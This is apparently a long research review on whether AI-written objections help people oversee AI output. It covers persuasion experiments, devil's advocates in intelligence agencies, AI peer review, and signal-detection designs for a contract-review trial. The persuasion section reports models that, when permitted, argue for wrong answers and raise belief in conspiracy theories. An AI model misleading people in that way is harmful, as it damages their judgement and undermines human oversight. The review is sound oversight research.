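Paying people to answer correctly does not seem to protect them from false arguments. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Those who worked alone were right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy was 82 percent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, argued for the right answer, and 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The model argued for each side about equally often, so its help and harm roughly cancelled out. Human persuaders, who earned money when they succeeded, changed accuracy less in both directions, to 78 and 62 percent.

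People became somewhat harder to mislead. With each further question, the share who followed Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share who followed its true ones did not clearly change. This is more encouraging than Jones and colleagues' results without feedback, but the improvement was slow.

Restricting the model to accurate arguments worked better. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Nearly all the theories were false. When GPT-4o had permission to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. In a later experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, and it raised belief by 4.6 points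 and lowered it by 11.0.

This one instruction removed most of the model's ability to mislead people and left its ability to correct them roughly intact. An AI objector should probably have the same instruction, although accurate statements can mislead too. For example, "Clause 22 sets a longer notice period" may be true of first-year contracts but irrelevant to the contract under review. Costello and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. If a model similarly refused to attack correct answers, a refusal would give the reviewer some evidence that the answer was correct, as a selective critic's silence does.

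### Counterarguments in moral dilemmas

People also change their minds on questions where nobody can check the answer. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two versions of the trolley problem. One involved diverting a trolley towards one person to save five, and the other involved pushing a man off a footbridge to save five. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their judgement. The researchers had prepared arguments for both sides.

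In the first dilemma, 32 percent of participants reversed their judgement, and in the second, 37 percent did. These rates are high for such familiar moral questions, but the experiment had no group that just answered twice or read an objection from a person, so some people might have changed their minds without the AI. Since neither dilemma has an agreed answer, the reversals cannot count as errors or corrections.

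People reversed their judgement more often when they had found it difficult and, in the first dilemma, when they were less confident in it. Neither general trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted reversal, so an organisation could not assume that sceptical or experienced reviewers would resist poor objections. Older adults changed their ratings more than younger adults in the first dilemma, but far fewer of them had used a language model before, so the difference may not be due to age itself.

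Such changes can last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a model that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Their judgements moved towards the model's approach, and much of the change remained two weeks later. A reviewer who handles many similar cases might carry the effect of one objection into later decisions.

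### AI analyses that change people's answers

Models do much less harm when they can argue for their own answers. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the American medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered alone, then read an analysis from one of eight models and could revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent.

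On average across the models, 2.8 percent of answers changed from right to wrong. That figure understates the risk to people who were already right, because it also counts answers that were wrong to begin with and could not get worse:

| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who started wrong and changed to the right answer | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| People who started right and changed to a wrong answer | 5.6% | 10.3% |

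Some people found the right answer after reading an analysis that reached the wrong one. The analysis may have contained useful facts, or a second look at the question may have helped. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the question without an analysis, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The better models helped more. GPT-5.1's analyses led to corrections in 25.6 percent of cases and new errors in 2.4 percent, compared with 15.1 and 6.6 percent for one small model. Across all models, 65 percent of answers were right, while participants were initially right 46 percent of the time, so following the models was usually a good idea. Instructing the same models to oppose each participant's answer would remove that advantage, because their position would no longer depend on their own analysis.

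## AI critics and devil's advocates in working institutions

Intelligence agencies have used human devil's advocates since the 1970s, and scientific conferences have recently begun giving AI critiques to the people who decide which papers to accept. In both settings, people are doing their normal jobs and their decisions have real consequences, but their accuracy is harder to measure than in an experiment. Surveys show that people like AI critics, and benchmarks show that the critics find errors, but neither shows that the critics improve people's decisions.

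### Devil's advocates in intelligence agencies

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Two days earlier, American intelligence agencies had reported that a major war was unlikely, and the attack surprised Israeli intelligence too. Officials in the United States and Israel concluded that they needed a formal way to challenge a consensus.

*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, the director of central intelligence, tried to build "an automatic challenge" into the analysis of American intelligence agencies. In January 1974, one of his deputies reported that a staff member had played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. The deputy also suggested adding an "artificial" dissent, clearly labelled as such, to reports that the agencies had approved unanimously year after year.

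Colby's staff then interviewed current and former intelligence managers, most of whom opposed a formal devil's advocate role. Some argued that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is playing a part. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second assessment that the agencies had no reason to think was correct. A person reviewing AI output faces the same difficulty when the system always supplies an objection.

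Some managers would have accepted a devil's advocate when a mistake could seriously harm the country. But the staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any real effect. The agencies never adopted the plan, although Marchio thinks it helped inspire later efforts, including a "Red Cell" set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Israel created a permanent devil's advocate unit inside its military intelligence directorate. *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 review from the Israeli research institute INSS, discusses a book about the unit by three writers with access to internal documents. They found that the unit worked better when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it. Its constant challenges strained relations with the analysts, and its staff sometimes knew less than the analysts about the subject in dispute. Attempts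 to introduce the practice in Israel's other main intelligence agencies were less successful.

The book judges the unit by whether it encourages competition between interpretations, not by whether its assessments are right. Competition may well improve analysis, but meeting this standard would not show that it does. A 2018 article by Eyal Pascovich, quoted in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, similarly describes the aim as encouraging doubt.

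The best-known case of a devil's advocate being right comes from the 2006 war in Lebanon, when a missile hit an Israeli naval ship and killed four people. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *devils advocacy and cyber security*, the ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such missiles. The devil's advocate had argued that Hezbollah did have them, but his objection did not protect the ship.

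This one good warning is also weak evidence of how useful his objections were in general. Judging that would require a count of how often the unit had challenged assessments that turned out to be right. Hamas's surprise attack in October 2023, when Israel had had the unit for about fifty years, is likewise a single case and cannot show that the unit was useless.

### AI reviews at a scientific conference

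The best-documented use of AI critics is in peer review, where researchers judge whether a journal or conference should publish a paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

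The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. They always listed weaknesses, much as an always-on objector would, but they listed strengths as well. Authors and committee members could then rate both AI and human reviews in a voluntary survey. It drew 5,834 responses, about 2,000 of them about AI reviews. People rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, including the first five in this table:

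| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews (scale from −2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
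| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. That may be partly because authors want advice on improving a paper, whereas the committee has to decide whether to accept it. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to respond.

Among the committee members who responded, 13.8 percent said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 percent said it had not. Even a good critic would change few evaluations if most were already sound, so the low figure is not necessarily a bad sign. But the survey could not show whether the people who changed their minds had been wrong before. Every paper received an AI review, so there was also no comparison group.

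### How accurate the criticisms are

Experts can check individual criticisms more reliably than they can judge a whole decision. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could also read the papers' data and code and search the web.

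| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Each paper's worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The comparison is not quite even, because each model could make at most five criticisms while human reviewers averaged about nine. The limit may have led the models to leave out weaker points.

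The AI reviews contained about four criticisms each on average. At 84 percent accuracy, about half of the reviews would include at least one wrong criticism if mistakes were independent. A reviewer therefore could not treat an objection alone as a sign that something was wrong with the paper.

The scientists complained most often that the models lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for publishing too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. An expert replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps that information internally and does not expect authors to publish it. The scientists also often complained that the models set too high a standard or wrongly reported something as missing. Claude criticised an air pollution paper for not correcting a known bias, although the paper gave the equation for the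 correction and explained it over several lines.

A reviewer can refute Claude's objection by reading the paper again, but would need to know the customs of particle physics to dismiss GPT-5.2's.

The models also did tedious work. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, which the expert rarely had time to do. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no equivalent in any human review, and 82 percent of those were correct.

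Even expert verdicts on individual criticisms are uncertain. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86 percent of the time. But the study's statistics imply that they would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance, because most criticisms were correct.

All 82 papers were eventually published, usually after revision, so the study has no rejected papers to compare them with. It shows that AI critics often find real faults in good papers, but not whether their criticisms would help an editor tell good papers from bad ones.

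### One hundred planted errors

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by planting the errors themselves, as OpenAI did when it tested code critics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

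The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about whether the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. An answer about clause 9 that leaves out clause 22 is also an omission, but it is easier to find because a critic with the contract can read the missing clause, while the information Litvak deleted was no longer anywhere in the paper.

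The benchmark did not measure false positives, which are criticisms of things that are not really wrong. Litvak did count each system's comments, and the figures for some of the systems show why this matters:

| System | Planted errors caught | Comments made | Comments per planted error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
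| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The best system made about 440 comments that did not match a planted error. Some were probably right, because the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked how many. The share of all its comments that were correct could therefore be anywhere from about 14 to 100 percent.

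If a reviewer needs five minutes to check a comment, 51 comments will take her more than four hours per paper. The system scores 71 whether nearly all of its comments are correct or only 14 percent are. She ends up with a thorough list of problems in the first case, but in the second she has to find seven correct comments among 44 incorrect ones, and may reject a sound paper if she misjudges some of them.

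Systems that commented more also tended to catch more errors, so part of the difference between them may come from how readily they commented. To get the 93 catches from the pooled systems, a reviewer would have to read all their comments. The scoring was also a weakness, because an AI judged whether each comment matched a planted error and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

Another experiment came closer to measuring false alarms by comparing automatic reviews of sound and flawed versions of the same papers. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to add logical flaws to nearly 150 AI research papers, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim or weakening a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. The flaws had no significant effect on how negative the reviews were, how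 much they discussed the soundness of the research, or their scores.

This result is compatible with Litvak's. A critic that makes fifty comments on every paper can catch most planted errors and still be as harsh about sound papers as about flawed ones. A reviewer who relied on the overall tone would learn almost nothing about whether a paper's logic was valid. She might do better by checking specific comments, but Dycke and Gurevych did not try to match comments with the flaws. The systems they tested are also older than most of those that Litvak tested.

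### Several people reading the same critique

When several reviewers read the same AI critique, their opinions may become less independent. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tried this with a paper that a conference had rejected. Its four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four new people, who could also consult the paper, read the same AI-written critique and gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6.

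Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored the four people to a borderline rating. This is only a hint, because the study covered one paper and had no group that rated it without the critique. Two of the four did not look at the paper, so they may have agreed because they had the same limited information.

If the effect is real, it could mislead whoever makes the final decision, because four similar ratings look like strong agreement but may mostly reflect one critique. Using several AI critics would not fully solve this, since models tend to share errors. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, two criticisms from different models made the same point about the same part of a paper 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for criticisms from two human reviewers.

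All four people found the task easier than writing an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had read the paper, thought it reduced quality and worried that the critique might be biased.

### Trials with real decisions

Two large randomised trials recorded which papers conferences accepted, but neither tested an AI critic of the papers themselves. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, had an AI criticise the reviewers. At ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, they randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews for feedback. The AI pointed out vague or unprofessional comments, as well as questions that the paper had already answered. It left about 2,700 reviews alone because they needed no improvement.

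Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the revised one in 89 cases. But the conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

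A similar acceptance rate does not mean the decisions were equally good. If a conference accepts 300 of 1,000 papers and feedback leads it to replace 50 weak papers with 50 strong ones, the rate is still 30 percent. An increase would be just as hard to interpret, because the additional papers could be good or bad.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0 and 26.5 percent, and scores were almost identical.

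In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers who were banned from using a model admitted using one, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser policy reported at least one prohibited use. The trial therefore shows that permitting limited help made little difference to decisions, but not what would happen if every reviewer received an AI critique.

Reviewers who choose to use AI may become more lenient. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which scores were about 0.14 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human reviews of the same papers, and AI assistance increased the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percent. These reviewers may not have asked the AI for objections, so a model assigned to find faults might have the opposite effect.

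It is also hard to establish which peer review decisions were right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

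## Study designs that could show whether counterarguments help

A trial of counterarguments needs AI outputs that researchers know to be right or wrong, which peer review rarely provides. It must count false alarms as well as caught errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study how people detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

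### Why counting caught errors misleads

Suppose the reviewers in the contracts office catch 50 percent of the AI's wrong answers and reject 10 percent of its right ones. The company then adds an objection to every answer, and they catch 70 percent of the wrong ones. This looks like a success. But if they now also reject 25 percent of the right answers, they are no better at telling the two apart:

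Without objections: d' = Z(0.50) − Z(0.10) = 0 + 1.282 = 1.28

With objections: d' = Z(0.70) − Z(0.25) = 0.524 + 0.675 = 1.20

Meanwhile c has fallen from 0.64 to 0.08, so the reviewers have become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. If false alarms had stayed at 10 percent, d' would have risen to 1.81. For 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, the results would be:

| | Errors caught (of 50) | Right answers rejected (of 950) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | d' |
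|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objections | 25 | 95 | 880 | 1.28 |
| Objections, with more false alarms | 35 | 238 | 747 | 1.20 |
| Objections, with no more false alarms | 35 | 95 | 890 | 1.81 |

A study that counted only caught errors would show the same gain of ten in both cases. When false alarms rise, though, reviewers also reject 143 more right answers. The company could have caught ten more errors with fewer false alarms by telling reviewers to be stricter. Reviewers with a d' of 1.28 who lowered their threshold until they caught 70 percent of errors would reject about 213 right answers, rather than 238.

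Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models check restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke one. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked its work. The models caught at least 99 percent of the errors on average, however detailed the account was. In an extreme case, though, one model rejected 58 percent of the correct recommendations when there was no account and 96 percent when the account was most elaborate. A study that measured only the share of errors caught would have missed these false rejections.

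Chen and colleagues also recorded the models' reasons for rejecting each recommendation, and in 98 percent of the catches, the reason was the criterion that was actually broken. A trial with people should record reasons too. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects the wrong answer about clause 9 because of an imaginary problem with clause 12 will be credited with catching an error she didn't notice.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

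Research on AI advice often uses other measures. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 10 of the 22 papers judged people only by their final decisions. Another 10 used an approach from 2023 that also takes account of what each person thought before seeing the advice. It produces two figures:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right.
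- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about contracts before she sees the AI's answers. She gets 100 wrong and the AI gets 50 wrong, including 20 that they both get wrong. They therefore disagree on 110 questions, and the AI is right on 80 of those. If she switches to the AI's answer on 60 of the 80, her relative AI reliance is 75 percent. If she keeps her answer on 18 of the other 30, where she was right, her relative self-reliance is 60 percent.

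Neither figure means much alone, since someone who always switched would score 100 percent on one and zero on the other. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) combines both figures into d', which measures how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong, and c, which measures their overall tendency to accept or reject advice. It counts accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The reviewer in this example would have a d' of 0.93.

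These measures leave out the 20 questions that she and the AI both got wrong. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's. Leaving those questions out is reasonable in a study of reliance, but an objection might help most on them, because nobody would otherwise challenge the answer. A trial of objections should therefore use d' across all outputs as its main measure.

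Asking people for a first answer also changes what the trial tests, because deciding before seeing the advice reduces overreliance by itself. Where *Beyond AI advice* had no first answers, it compared people who received advice with a control group that received none, and inferred from the difference how often people had followed the AI.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's payoffs with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Some of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest comes from failing to tell one case from another. This is close to the distinction between c and d', but it also shows how much each problem lowers the payoff.

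### A trial with six groups

A trial could randomly assign reviewers to six groups that judge the same AI answers with the contracts available. The groups would differ in what happens after reviewers read each answer and before they decide.

| Group | Before deciding, the reviewer... | Compare with | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer alone | does nothing further | – | – |
| Recheck | gets two more minutes and a neutral prompt to check again | AI answer alone | Does extra time help? |
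| Own reasons | writes one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong | Recheck | Does looking for opposing reasons help more than checking again? |
| Always-on objection | reads an AI objection to every answer | Recheck; own reasons | Does a ready-made argument help more than extra time, or more than her own reasons? |
| Selective objection | reads an objection only if a separate model has answered the question differently | Always-on objection | Does it help to hear only from a model that disagrees? |
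| Human dissent | reads an objection only if a colleague has answered the question differently | Selective objection | Does a person's disagreement help more than a model's? |

Several of the experiments on AI arguments had no recheck group, so they could not rule out that people benefited just from taking a second look.

In the last two groups, reviewers would get the neutral prompt whenever there was no objection, so that they had as much time as reviewers in the other groups. They would also need to know how the system worked, because otherwise they could not tell whether the lack of an objection meant that the second model agreed or that nobody had checked.

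The same model should write the objections for the always-on and selective groups. Both groups would then read identical text about every answer the model disputed, and differ only in whether objections also appeared on the rest. The comparison with human dissent is harder to control, because a colleague may be more or less accurate than the second model and may make different mistakes. The researchers should therefore report how often each dissenter objected to wrong answers and to right ones. They should also check whether reviewers did better than someone who rejected every disputed answer. If not, the company could send disputed answers straight to a lawyer.

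The timing of the objection matters too. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had people without medical training search mammograms, some with computer marks on suspicious areas. People missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after a first look than when they appeared with the image, and false alarms did not rise. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they did so for only 34 percent of images. Reviewers might ignore an optional objection just as often, so the trial should show it to everyone in the group. However, Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of the image at first if they knew marks would follow, so the trial should record how much of the contract reviewers read before the objection appears.

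The study should also record the steps between the objection and the decision. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They found that nearly all studies measured reliance but few measured the other two directly. The reviewer may need a link to clause 22 if an objection makes her doubt the answer but she never opens the clause, or a lawyer if she opens it and misreads it.

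### The same objection with two labels

Nemeth's experiments suggest that people respond differently to the same words when they know the speaker was asked to say them. Researchers could test this with AI by showing identical objections under two labels, "assigned to object" and "reached a different answer". Chen and colleagues used a similar design, keeping each recommendation and the evidence fixed and changing only the accompanying account and the labels on the evidence.

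The simplest method would be to invent the labels, but that would deceive participants. Researchers could instead find a model that had already reached a different answer and instruct it to object. Both labels would then be true, but "assigned to object" would still mislead participants, who would probably assume the model had no view of its own.

A more honest method uses two models and a list of standard objections, such as "Clause 22 may set a longer notice period". One model has to pick an objection to every answer. The other answers the question independently and picks an objection only if it disagrees. When both models pick the same objection, it has two sources, and each label accurately describes one of them. Researchers would use only these objections. They would tell participants at the start that some objections had more than one source and that the label named one of them, and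 explain the full procedure afterwards.

Each objection would carry the "assigned" label for half the reviewers and the "different answer" label for the rest, so the label would give no clue to whether the answer was wrong. This design could separate two explanations of Nemeth's results. If people merely discount assigned objections, the "assigned" label should lead them to reject fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, which would raise c and leave d' about the same. If real disagreement makes people think more carefully, d' should be higher with the "different answer" label.

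This experiment would need fairly few decisions, because about half of the disputed answers would contain errors if the two models were equally accurate. But it could not show which kind of objector a company should use, because its labels don't provide the evidence that a second model's disagreement does in ordinary work.

### How many errors the trial needs

In the experiment on reporting illegal posts, 46 percent of people chose the right provision when the AI had highlighted a wrong one. Suppose objections would raise this to 60 percent, which is half the gain from evaluative AI. The standard formula gives the number of wrong answers that each group would have to judge:

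n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.46)² ≈ 195

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, so it would detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. Each group needs about 200 judgements of wrong answers. If 5 percent of the AI's answers are wrong, each group must review 4,000 answers, for a total of 24,000 across all six groups. At three minutes per answer, the reviews would take 1,200 hours.

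With 3,800 right answers in each group, the trial could detect a rise in the false alarm rate from 10 to about 12 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty in d' would come from the 200 wrong answers.

The formula also assumes that the 200 judgements are independent. They will not be if each reviewer makes several, because some reviewers are better than others. If each reviewer judged five wrong answers and the correlation between one person's results was 0.1, the trial would need 1.4 times as many judgements, or 280 per group. With 20 wrong answers per reviewer, it would need 580 per group. It is therefore better to have many reviewers who each judge a few answers, although that makes it harder to see how people change over time.

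The table of groups lists six comparisons, so even if objections made no difference, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would look significant. Correcting for this would raise the requirement to about 300 wrong answers per group. The researchers could instead name one main comparison in advance, such as always-on objection against rechecking.

Individual scores would be very rough. A reviewer who catches all five errors in a batch of 100 answers has a hit rate of 100 percent, which makes d' infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors in the batch. Her hit rate becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92 percent. If she also rejected 10 of the 95 correct answers, her d' would be 2.6 after the same correction. If she had missed one error, it would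 be 1.9. Because one answer can change a score that much, researchers should combine results across batches and reviewers before comparing the groups.

### Realistic error rates

The easiest way to reduce the work is to use an enriched sample, which contains a higher proportion of errors than reviewers would normally see. If half the answers were wrong, each group would need only 400 answers instead of 4,000.

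But people behave differently when errors are common. Kunar describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present (c shifted by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell whether one was present (d') did not change significantly. The true shift in c may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

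This suggests that an enriched trial could estimate d' reasonably well but would overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work. All of these experiments involved visual search, however, and enrichment would also change how often objections are correct. In an evenly split sample, half of an always-on objector's objections would be to wrong answers, compared with 5 percent at the realistic rate, so reviewers would have good reason to take them more seriously. For the selective critic described earlier, about 88 percent of flags would be correct in the evenly split sample, instead of 27 percent.

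A high error rate also makes checking more worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this with an AI reviewer that could look up each of nine lines in a draft. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each missed error meant losing 10 hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes to avoid a possible loss of 600 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error. When told that the rate was 2 percent, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases. People may not calculate this precisely, but a busy reviewer has the same reason to skip the contract when errors are rare, and a strong reason to read it in a trial where half the answers are wrong.

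Studies should also give participants about as much feedback as they would get at work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in c when people learned the right answer after every decision, which contract reviewers seldom do.

As a compromise, researchers could run the trial in two stages. They could first use a sample with extra AI errors to eliminate the designs that show no sign of improving d'. They could then test the best design against rechecking at the realistic error rate, which would take 8,000 decisions instead of 24,000.

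### Planted errors and expert reviewers

Researchers can plant errors or use the AI's own. Planting takes less work, because researchers know which answers are wrong without having lawyers read every contract. But it may make a selective critic look more effective than it would be on natural errors, because a second model is likely to share some of the first model's natural errors, while there is no particular reason to expect it to share planted ones. Errors found in past work are not representative either, because they exclude the ones nobody noticed.

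Planted errors can also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people looked for a letter that appeared in a tenth of the displays. They found the letter in more of those displays when the researchers added others that always contained it and revealed it afterwards. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained that kind. Airports similarly project fake weapons onto X-ray images of bags to train and monitor screeners.

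If a trial planted many missing clauses, reviewers might get better at noticing missing clauses but no better at noticing misread dates. Planted cases do not always improve detection, however. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A sensible trial would include some natural errors and report the results for those separately.

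The errors should also vary in how obvious they are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29 percent of planted two-point errors, 41 percent of three-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors. Overall they caught 44 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, which gives a d' of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17 percent) as when it was wrong (21 percent). Studies should therefore record what reviewers decide to do with an answer, not only whether they agree with it.

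Most research on AI advice has used novices rather than experts, including 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Expertise may improve performance without protecting people from a change in criterion. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their knowledge had no effect on c. Novices could therefore help test a trial's procedure, but only people who read contracts for a living can show how much an objection about clause 22 adds to what they already know.

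### The cost of mistakes and time

A group of oversight researchers, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a trial should not treat an invalid cancellation as equal to an unnecessary reading of a contract. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions have no separate value, it simplifies to:

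β = (share of right outputs / share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

The reviewer should reject an answer when her evidence is at least β times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. The matching criterion, c, is ln(β)/d'. Suppose 5 percent of answers are wrong and a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Then β is (95/5)/10 = 1.9, and a reviewer with a d' of 1.28 should have a c of 0.5, so she should still lean towards accepting answers. If a missed error does 50 times as much harm, β is 0.38 and the best c is about −0.8, so she should lean strongly towards rejecting them.

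The same objections can therefore be harmful in one office and useful in another. This table applies both cost ratios to the opening example, counting each false alarm as one unit:

| | Total cost if a missed error costs 10 | Total cost if a missed error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No objections | 345 | 1,345 |
| Objections, with more false alarms | 388 | 988 |
| Telling reviewers to be stricter | 363 | 963 |
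| Objections, with no more false alarms | 245 | 845 |

When missed errors cause serious harm, objections are better than no objections even if they do not improve d' (reviewers' ability to tell errors from correct output). But telling reviewers to be stricter costs less, so the trial should report both d' and the total cost.

Objections also take time. If each one adds two minutes to a decision, 1,000 answers will take 33 more hours. The company could instead use those hours to read 100 contracts in full, at 20 minutes each. If it chose them at random, it would expect to find only five wrong answers, and reviewers would have caught about half of those anyway. Objections that caught ten more errors without more false alarms would be a much better use of the time.

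Reviewers also consider their own time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why a rational person may therefore accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a correct decision earns £1, a wrong one costs £1, and working out the answer takes effort worth 20p. The effort is worthwhile only if it makes a correct decision at least 10 percentage points more likely. Someone who would be right 95 percent of the time alone should therefore accept any answer that is more than 85 percent likely to be right.

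In an experiment with 180 people, a bonus for solving the cases where the AI was unsure reduced overreliance. A flat bonus for solving any case encouraged people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. A trial of counterarguments should therefore give every group the same pay and deadlines, similar to those reviewers have at work.

### Repeated use

An objection that surprises a reviewer at first may go unnoticed a month later. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described checking an AI's work carefully at first and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Behavior can also change quickly. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received recommendations lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

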